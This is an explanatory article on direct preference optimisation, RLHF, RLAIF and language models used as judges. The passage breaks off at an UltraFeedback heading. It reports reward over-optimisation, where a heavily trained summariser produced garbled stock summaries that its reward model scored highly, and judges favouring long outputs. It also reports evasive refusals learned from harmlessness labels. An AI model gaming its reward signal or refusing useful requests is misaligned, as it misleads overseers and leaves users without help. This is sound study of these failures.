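# Direct preference optimisation for text generation, with language models as judges of the preferred output

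## Preference pairs, judge models and over-optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, tunes a language model on pairs of outputs in which the better one is marked. Developers apply it after training the model on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. At first people marked the better output, but increasingly a second language model, called the judge, does this because asking people is slow and expensive. Using a judge raises the questions of how well its choices match people's and what happens to a text generator that is trained heavily to satisfy those choices.

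DPO was slow to catch on. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts that no clearly important model used it until the autumn of 2023, when developers found that it needed much smaller training steps than they had been taking. Most open models since then have gone through some form of preference training. Developers now use preference training for writing that a program can't check, alongside a newer kind of training that rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation.

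### From a forum post to a preference pair

A woman writes on a wedding-planning forum on Reddit that her mother left when she was 14. On Friday she is going to look at dresses with her future mother-in-law, and she is afraid she will cry and cause offence. She is also struggling to put together a bridal party, because her best friend lives out of state and her sister, whom she is not close to, expects to be maid of honour.

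A language model produced two summaries of this post. In summary A, the writer doubts whether to try on dresses at all and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B says in a single sentence that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. B is accurate but leaves out most of the post. A covers more but includes a doubt about trying on dresses that the post never quite states. Of the seven people who compared the summaries, four chose A and three chose B.

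The example comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project that collected 64,832 such comparisons. Labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean, which exposes ambiguities that a reader who knows the story would miss. Then they read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions put most weight on capturing the essence of the post, then on clarity and accuracy, and least on style.

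Training discards nearly all of this, including the confidence rating and any record of a split vote. It keeps only a preference pair, which consists of a prompt (the post) and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The researchers picked the wedding post because it was hard, but most pairs in the collection had only one labeller, so the label on a pair like this depends a good deal on who the labeller was. "Chosen" is also a relative term. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong, and the chosen one merely less so.

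### Why comparisons and not model answers

Instead of learning from preferences, a model can learn to imitate example responses, such as good summaries. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual step before preference training. But SFT treats every departure from the example alike. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym if neither appears in the example, and that the model learns to imitate bad examples as well as good ones.

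An automatic score does not solve the problem either. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the overlap in wording with a human-written summary. In the OpenAI study, it agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between outputs of the supervised models. On outputs of a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

In translation, open-ended question answering and story writing, many different texts would be acceptable, and no list of them exists. Comparing responses avoids the need for such a list, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. For example, a reader who could never write a decent short story can still say which of two is duller. Lambert extends the point to models that supervise data collection. A preference pair also includes a response to avoid, which a single example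 to copy does not.

### The older route: reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the standard way to train on preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps, and most of DPO's vocabulary comes from it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first produces a model that can do the task passably. Training then continues from this model. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has drifted.

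Next they train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a number in place of a word. Nobody tells it what the right number is. It has only the pairs to go on, and the link between pairs and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. (Psychologists had been measuring things by comparison for some time before that; *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces the practice to Thurstone's work of 1927.) If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

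P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of winning. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, rising to about 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty, or loss, is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. For the wedding post, a gap of about 0.29 in favour of A would fit all seven votes best. With a single vote for A, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, and only the rest of the data limits the gap.

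The formula also assumes that every response has one true strength and that disagreement is noise around it. But the three people who chose B may have cared more about accuracy than coverage, and a single scale of quality can't represent that difference in priorities.

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Left alone, this process would chase the score anywhere, so Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drift:

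reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the post, y the summary, π the policy's probability for that summary and π_ref the reference model's. β (beta) sets how much reward the policy loses for drifting from the reference model, and a smaller β lets it drift further. At β = 0.05, the value in the main runs, a summary that the policy makes ten times likelier than the reference model does loses about 0.12 points of reward. The KL divergence is the average of the formula's logarithm over the policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The larger of the two main policies ended at a KL divergence of 14. That makes a typical summary about a million times likelier under the policy than under the reference model, which over forty tokens (words or pieces of words) is a factor of about 1.4 per token.

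The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into one stock response. It also keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text used to train the reward model, where the scores are somewhat reliable.

Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts in 61% of comparisons. This win rate was 43% for a model ten times the size trained with SFT alone. But the reinforcement learning step for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, and the method requires training several models and keeping them in balance. DPO uses the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry formula to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

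### Where the pairs come from

Offline pairs exist before training starts and stay fixed. On-policy pairs contain responses sampled from the policy as it trains, with fresh labels. Many practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely to include responses from the same family of models as the policy, such as the SFT model that training starts from. The OpenAI team combined elements of offline and on-policy collection. It sent labellers large batches, retrained on everything collected so far, and sampled some of the next batch from the improved policies.

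The distinction between offline and on-policy pairs matters because a policy changes as it trains. Offline pairs may compare texts that another model wrote, with habits the policy does not share, and after enough training the policy may produce responses unlike anything in the data. Lambert considers on-policy data particularly important for good results, but concedes that the need for it is not well documented. On-policy data is also more expensive, because every round requires new labels. Human labellers take weeks and must be paid again for each round, which is a large part of the appeal of a judge model.

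### Judges

A judge is a model that scores responses or picks the better of two. It is usually a general-purpose language model given a written prompt, so a developer can change its criteria by editing the prompt, whereas changing a reward model's criteria takes new data and training.

The two main forms of judging are pointwise and pairwise, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for both. In the pointwise prompt, the judge is given one response and must write out its reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the pairwise prompt, the judge is given two responses to the same question and must choose the better one.

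Asking a judge model to compare two responses directly can produce far fewer ties than asking it to score each one separately. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both methods on 7,000 pairs, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. When the judge scored the responses separately on a scale from 0 to 100, it used only about twenty distinct values, and the two scores tied on 59.8% of pairs. When it saw both responses together, it declared a tie on 3.9%. The experiment also had a gold-standard judge, whose verdicts it treated as the truth. On the pairs where the scores had tied but the gold standard had a preference, direct comparison gave a verdict almost every time and agreed with the gold standard in 78.5% of cases.

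So direct comparison has a clear advantage for making preference pairs, at least with that judge, but it needs more calls to the judge. Sixteen responses to one prompt need sixteen scores, but comparing each with every other takes 120 comparisons. Some datasets therefore start from scores, taking the top-rated response as "chosen" and a lower-rated one as "rejected". Some tasks also need scores anyway. For example, the mark for a student's mathematics solution shouldn't depend on what other students wrote.

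*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists both labelling training data and evaluating the finished model as applications of pairwise judging. The evaluation typically compares the model's outputs with a rival's and reports a win rate. Problems arise when the same judge, or a closely related one, is used for both. If a judge favours long answers, it will label them as better, the policy will learn to write them, and the evaluation will record an improvement. The win rate then measures how well the training worked, but is weak evidence of whether anyone would want the result.

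### Over-optimisation

Three things are easily confused: the training signal (a reward model's score, or the labels on a set of pairs), the evaluator that measures the policy afterwards, and what people want from the text. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, argue that developers tend to assume these move together, though nothing guarantees it. They observe that reinforcement learning practitioners commonly take a rising reward as proof of a better model, although reward models typically agree with held-out human choices only 60–75% of the time.

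Over-optimisation is training past the point where a better score on the training signal still means better output by the standard that matters. In an extreme case from OpenAI's summarisation work, the team trained one policy against an early reward model until its KL divergence reached about 250, and labellers then compared its output with human-written summaries. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a flatmate's rent used nearly the same words, with the same misspellings and a closing "pls halp". The reward model rated such summaries highly. Labellers had liked the output of policies trained lightly against the same reward model, so its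 scores became misleading only when training went further.

That failure was obvious, and the evaluators were people. A milder failure could be mistaken for progress if the evaluator were a judge model. DPO drops the reward model but still has this problem. Lambert and Calandra acknowledge that it closes one of the gaps by tying reward and policy together, but the pairs are still a limited sample of somebody's preferences, and the evaluator is still separate.

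Human judges are fallible too. In the OpenAI training data, two labellers agreed on the same pair 72% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another about 73% of the time on the pairs where the team checked. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was due to carelessness or chance, but not all of it. People also have biases that no instruction asks for. Lambert lists preferences for flattery, length, certain kinds of formatting, and responses that open well. Human labels are therefore a training signal with errors of its own, and agreement between labellers is the benchmark for a judge model. A model that matched a labeller on 72% of those pairs would be doing as well as a second labeller.

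## The original DPO experiments on summaries and dialogue (2023)

In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University published *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced a way to skip the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. They started with the same penalised reward that OpenAI had used for its summaries, derived the policy that maximises it, and rearranged the result into a loss that needs only preference pairs. They then trained models on film reviews, Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. GPT-4 judged the summaries and the conversations, and 25 volunteers judged some of the summaries to check GPT-4's judgements.

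### Deriving the loss

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over the policy's own responses y. If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, the maximum would have an exact formula, which earlier researchers had already derived:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible response, makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.3 points above another, its probability relative to the other's is e³, or about 20, times what it was under the reference model. At β = 1 the factor is only 1.35.

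Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Substituting π* then gives the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π = π* maximises the original objective.

Nobody can use the formula directly, because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^188 possible texts of forty tokens, and the sum needs the reward of every one. DPO gets round this by running the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

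r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

For any policy, this equation gives a reward that would make that policy the best one. Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, and the two responses in a preference pair share a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one,

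P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( β log [π*(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π*(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and takes the negative logarithm, just as in training a reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

DPO minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs. It is an ordinary classification loss for predicting which of two responses the labeller chose. Computing it takes four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. A language model can compute the log-probability of any text in a single pass, by summing over its tokens.

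The term β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this implicit reward.

Giving up the separate reward model does not, in principle, limit what the policy can learn. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the best policy, so two reward functions that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has exactly one interchangeable version of the form β log [π/π_ref], provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

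However, the last step of the derivation is less rigorous than it looks. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial whose co-authors include Stefano Ermon of the original DPO team, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out that π* was the solution to a particular problem, while π can be any policy that makes the loss small. They repeat a toy example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). The reference model produces response A half the time, response B half the time and response C never. The only preference pair has A chosen over B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, regardless of how the rest is split between A and C. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always produces A. RLHF can't produce the first policy, because its formula multiplies the reference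 model's probability for C, which is zero.

The example is extreme, because real reference models give every text some probability, and DPO starts from the reference model and moves in small steps. It still shows a gap in the loss, which depends only on the responses in the pairs and does not directly control where the rest of the probability goes.

### A pair worked through

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the log-probabilities of the two responses are as follows, using natural logarithms.

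| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Policy after some training | −37 | −43 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | +3 | −5 |
| Implicit reward (β × log-ratio) | +0.3 | −0.5 |

Before training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693, the same as if each response had a 50% chance of being preferred. After training, the gap between the log-ratios is 3 − (−5) = 8. Multiplying by β gives 0.8, so the loss is −log σ(0.8), about 0.371. If the implicit rewards were real scores, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the chosen response a 69% chance of being preferred.

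The changes in probability are much larger than the changes in reward. The policy makes the chosen response about 20 times likelier than the reference model does, and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. β determines how much a given change in probability changes the reward. At β = 0.5, the same changes in probability would give a reward gap of 4 and a loss of 0.018, leaving almost no loss to reduce. Although the DPO loss contains no separate penalty for drift, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a smaller change in probability is enough to fit the label.

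The reference model in this example makes the rejected response about seven times as likely as the chosen one. DPO rewards the policy for improving on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the two responses in the wrong order. If training had moved the policy only to −39.5 and −38.5, the loss would have fallen to 0.644, but the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO can get stuck in this state because each pair's influence on the policy weakens as the policy improves on the reference model.

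This matters more the further behind the chosen response starts. In the worked example, the pull has weakened only from 0.5 to 0.45 by the time the policy assigns the two responses equal probability. If the reference model had favoured the rejected response by 40 in log-probability instead of 2, the pull would be down to 0.018 by that point, and training would nearly have stopped. A chosen response that is much longer than the rejected one can start that far behind, since every extra token lowers the total log-probability. RLHF has a similar problem. At β = 0.1, its ideal policy would also still favour the rejected response in the worked example unless more than about 55% of people preferred the chosen one. Yang and colleagues accept that as the intended compromise between reward and drift, but they object that the derivation of DPO assumes the problem does not arise.

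### What each update does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters. For one pair it is

−β · σ( r̂(y_r) − r̂(y_c) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. Training steps against the gradient, so the square bracket pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down.

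The σ term is the pair's weight, the "pull" of the previous paragraphs. It equals 0.5 for every pair at the start. In the worked example it falls to σ(−0.8), or about 0.31, because the policy already ranks the pair correctly. If training had moved the policy equally far in the wrong direction, the weight would have risen to 0.69. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. The labeller will have marked some of those pairs wrongly, but they are weighted in the same way as the rest.

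The weight also keeps training stable. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's without the weight. It keeps lowering the rejected response's probability, however unlikely that response already is. Its summary of a Reddit post about a girlfriend who had not answered her texts began "girl when when when" and repeated "when" for many lines. They used the method as a baseline for film reviews but dropped it from the other experiments because its output was mostly meaningless.

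Lambert notes that DPO cannot use the strength of a preference. A pair of outputs that a labeller could barely choose between counts as much as a pair with an obvious winner.

### How good a reward model is the policy?

The policy defines an implicit reward, which a developer could use to score new responses, but with mediocre results. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The implicit models did worse on test responses that had been paraphrased or translated into another language. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds, they did about as well as the ordinary models or better.

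This is because the two compute their scores differently. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and two paraphrases tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward adds up the probabilities of particular tokens, so training that raises the score of one wording may leave the score of another wording of the same answer unchanged, or even lower it.

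A model that can rank responses may still be unable to write good ones. Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start. On new networks, its implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a valid route itself. The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, and a valid route can become a thousand times more likely and still be very unlikely.

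*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes a less controlled comparison. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters scores 55 on average, and a dedicated reward model built on the same base model scores 68. The two were trained on different data, so the difference is not all due to the method.

### Film reviews: labels from a classifier

The first experiment used an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward and involved no human judgement. The policy, GPT-2-large, received the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all.

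The main baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF most often uses. The team ran training 22 times across several methods, each time with a different setting for how far the policy could drift, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of drift. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores, although DPO had only the preference pairs.

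This is good evidence that DPO optimises its objective efficiently, at least on a small problem, but it does not show whether the reviews were good. The same classifier labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so a policy that exploited a quirk of the classifier would have scored as well as one that wrote convincing praise.

### Reddit summaries and news articles

For summaries, the researchers used the Reddit posts and the human preference pairs from the OpenAI project. The policy was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. The pairs were strictly offline data because their summaries came from OpenAI's models, not GPT-J.

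GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, the best setting for PPO. (Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token; at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.) PPO was much more sensitive to temperature than DPO, and at high temperatures it fell to the level of GPT-J without any preference training. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the chosen summaries alone barely improved on the starting model. DPO also did better than "best of N", which samples N summaries from the starting model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

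DPO's four-point lead over PPO may understate what DPO could do, because the team had hardly tuned β. But the PPO baseline may also have been undertuned, since later comparisons suggest that careful tuning helps PPO a lot.

The same two policies then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which were not in their preference training data. DPO beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO in 26%. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%.

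### Dialogue

The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations between people and an AI assistant, collected by the AI company Anthropic. Each ends with two responses from a language model, one of which a person preferred. No supervised model was available for this data, so the team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses to serve as the reference model. GPT-4 then compared each method's responses with the preferred ones in the test set.

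DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses. It matched or beat best of 128, which needs 128 samples for every question. The experiment had no proper comparison with PPO. The team tried a public PPO model trained on the same data but could find no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model, so they used best of 128 as a rough proxy for PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* later compared the two methods directly on Anthropic's data, again with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties, according to the figures that Zeng and colleagues reproduce.

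Some of GPT-4's individual verdicts are odd. When asked "what is 7 plus 2", the DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The human-preferred response in the dataset was "11", which is wrong, but GPT-4 preferred it to the DPO model's response and called it direct and accurate.

### Checking GPT-4 against people

To check whether GPT-4 was a fair judge, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, and gave each of them 25 pairs of summaries. The volunteers saw the post with both summaries and chose the one that did a better job of summarising the most important points. They answered "I can't tell" only about 1% of the time.

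GPT-4 judged the same kind of pairs of summaries with two prompts. The simple prompt used the same question the volunteers answered. The concise prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant details and that "A good summary is both precise and concise." With both prompts, GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison before choosing A or B, and the summaries appeared in random order.

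Every comparison was between PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, and one of three alternatives: DPO, the supervised model without preference training, or PPO at temperature 1, which writes much worse summaries.

| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
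| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (simple) with people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (concise) with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement of people with each other | 65% | not measured | 87% |

PPO slightly outperformed DPO when the judge model was given the simple prompt, but DPO outperformed PPO with the concise prompt. The policies and the judge model were the same in both comparisons, and only the wording of the prompt changed.

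The researchers attribute the reversal to GPT-4's preference for longer and more repetitive summaries than people like, which the concise prompt partly corrected. The volunteers answered the simple question and still gave DPO its highest win rate, presumably because they count padding as a fault without being told to. Under both prompts, GPT-4 also gave lower win rates than people did to all three methods compared with PPO at temperature 0. The gap was largest for the supervised model, which had a win rate of 43% from people and only 27% or 32% from GPT-4, depending on the prompt.

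The comparison of DPO with PPO used only 150 pairs of summaries, so each of GPT-4's win rates has a margin of error of about eight points. Neither 47% nor 54% is clearly different from an even split, and changing the prompt shifted the result by a net of about ten pairs. The human figure comes from 272 judgments, with two people judging most pairs. Its margin of error is about seven points, which leaves DPO narrowly ahead.

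GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often under the simple prompt (70%) than under the concise one (67%), yet its win rate under the simple prompt was further from the human win rate. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate. If the percentages all cover the same judgments, GPT-4 sided with PPO against a person in roughly 20% of cases under the simple prompt, and with DPO against a person in roughly 10%. Under the concise prompt the figures were about 18% and 15%, so its errors were slightly more frequent but closer to balanced.

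A judge's mistakes do little harm to a measured win rate if they are balanced, and the team sensibly chose the concise prompt for its main results. A consistent bias matters more in training data, because the policy learns it, and a single agreement rate does not show whether a judge is biased.

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy for people, since it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Their conclusion is fair, but 65% agreement is a low standard. Two people with independent lapses of attention will disagree with each other more often than either would with a judge that always gave the majority view. When people agree with each other 65% of the time, such a judge could agree with individuals up to about 77% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them at most 70% of the time, so it had room to improve. Agreement was far higher when one summary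 was plainly worse, as with PPO at temperature 1, but developers least need a judge for those comparisons.

Wording alone can change the verdicts of newer judges too. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models pairs of instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. Compared with repeating the same prompt, rewording it reduced a judge's agreement with itself by about 4.5 percentage points when the task was to pick the better of two responses, and by about 18 points when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that equivalent prompts could reverse a judge's majority verdict on some questions, and argues that "the judge" should mean a model together with its prompt.

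Only one of the two 2023 prompts mentioned concision, so they were not equivalent. A better judge model would not remove that difference, and arguably shouldn't, since ignoring the request for concision would make it a worse judge. Somebody has to decide what the prompt asks for, and in this experiment that decision changed the winner.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO uses only two models during training, the policy and the reference model. It needs no separate reward model, no sampling from the policy during training, and no critic, the extra model PPO uses to estimate how much reward a half-written response is likely to earn. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the critic takes up further computation and memory. A developer can also run the reference model over the dataset once, store its log-probabilities and unload it,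 which Lambert says halves peak memory use. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times that of DPO.

PPO trains on fresh responses from the current policy, while DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) emphasises. If the policy develops a fault that appears nowhere in the preference pairs, no label will correct it. This is one likely reason the 2023 result has not held up as a general ranking of the two methods. Lambert reads the later comparisons as putting reinforcement learning slightly ahead. But the quality of the data matters more than the choice of method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites an improvement of about 8% from better preference data, against 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO.

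DPO still depends on the quality of the labels. Without a reward model, the policy fits the preference pairs directly, including any labelling mistakes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites several experiments in which DPO was more sensitive to data quality than PPO. The loss is the same whoever labels the pairs, so the same few lines of code trained the film-review policy on a classifier's preferences and the summarisation policy on those of paid labellers.

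The quality measurements from these experiments are now out of date, because the models had at most 6 billion parameters and the judge was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The derivation and the loss are still in use. The DPO model's win rate on dialogue dipped slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues did not know whether this was over-optimisation.

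## Replacing human labels with a model's: RLAIF and UltraFeedback (2023)

In the original DPO experiments on summaries and dialogue, people labelled the training pairs, and GPT-4 only evaluated the results. Two projects that first appeared later in 2023 used a judge model to label the training pairs. Google's RLAIF study compared a judge's labels with human ones on the same tasks. UltraFeedback, a large collection of responses scored by GPT-4, became a common source of pairs for training open models with DPO.

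### Why use a judge's labels?

The most obvious reason to replace human labels with a model's is cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that GPT-4 could label a pair of Reddit summaries for $0.06 at 2023 prices, even if it read every pair twice and wrote an explanation each time. Google's labelling service would have charged about $0.67 for a person to read the same text. At those rates, the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's summarisation project would cost about $3,900 with GPT-4 and $43,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labellers and setting up the model as a judge.

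Judges also make larger and more varied datasets possible. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *UltraFeedback* that limits on time, money and labellers' knowledge had kept open collections of human preferences small or confined to a few tasks. They add that a judge's labels should improve as judge models do. A judge can also label new outputs while the policy is still training, which is rarely practical with human labellers.

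An editable prompt is also useful when a developer wants to change the labelling standard, as Anthropic did in 2022. It had earlier asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses, and they often chose refusals like "I can't answer that", so models trained on their choices became evasive. Anthropic then wanted responses that explained the model's objections, but its existing labels rewarded evasion, and it would have had to pay people again for new ones.

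In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's. For each pair of responses, the judge received one of 16 written principles, picked at random. One was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge labelled 182,831 pairs, while humans still labelled helpfulness. The team then trained a reward model on both sets of labels and used it for reinforcement learning.

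Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than one trained on human labels. But the instructions for this evaluation told them to prefer non-evasive responses, and the human training labels predated that instruction, so the comparison favoured the judge. Over-trained policies also became harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. The team rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and the samples seemed to improve. A list of principles is much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels.

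### RLAIF: a judge's labels against human ones

Lee and colleagues directly compared human labels with a model's, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They used OpenAI's pairs of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. For each task they trained one reward model on human labels and another on a judge's labels, then trained a policy against each. They call training with the judge's labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained the policies with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm simpler than PPO, rather than with DPO. The judge was the large version of PaLM 2, then Google's main family of language models, and the policy was the extra-small version.

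For summaries, the judge's prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then gave the post and both summaries. The judge first generated an explanation of which summary was better. The researchers added this explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=". They then took the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. Because a response's position can affect a judge's preference, they repeated the process with the summaries swapped and averaged the two results.

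Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average, 0.6, is a soft label, and the reward model's loss for the pair is

loss = −0.6 log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.4 log σ(r_B − r_A).

This loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and rises beyond that, whereas the loss for a hard label keeps falling as the gap widens. An uncertain verdict therefore cannot push the scores far apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, provided the judge did not reason in writing first. After written reasoning, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and they got the best results by clamping them to between 40% and 60%. The original DPO loss takes only hard labels, although the same two-term formula would work with implicit rewards as the scores.

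Three human raters then ranked each set of responses from the policies. The table shows win rates before and after a statistical adjustment for length.

| | Summaries | Summaries, length-adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

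Judge labels and human labels worked about equally well. But the policies trained on them both wrote summaries more than a fifth longer than the SFT model's, and adjusting for length removed over half of their lead on that task. On another dataset, from Stanford, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the same adjustment.

For harmless dialogue, raters marked each response separately as harmless or harmful. They marked 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses as harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. This is the only task on which training with the judge's labels gave clearly better results than training with human ones. But a model that refused every request would score 100%, so the measure does not show whether the responses were useful.

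Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no gain. A policy trained on both beat the SFT model in 71% of comparisons, and one trained on human labels alone beat it in 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on AI labels first and then refining with human ones might work better, but they did not try it.

Better labels seemed to help. With a bare prompt, the judge agreed with people on 76.1% of the test pairs of summaries, and with detailed instructions and an explanation it agreed on 78.0%. Raters preferred the policy trained on the second set of labels in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after adjusting for length. But that policy's reward model predicted human preferences less accurately than the other policy's did, at 74.2% against 77.9%. This result is hard to interpret with only two policies to compare.

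### UltraFeedback: from scores to pairs

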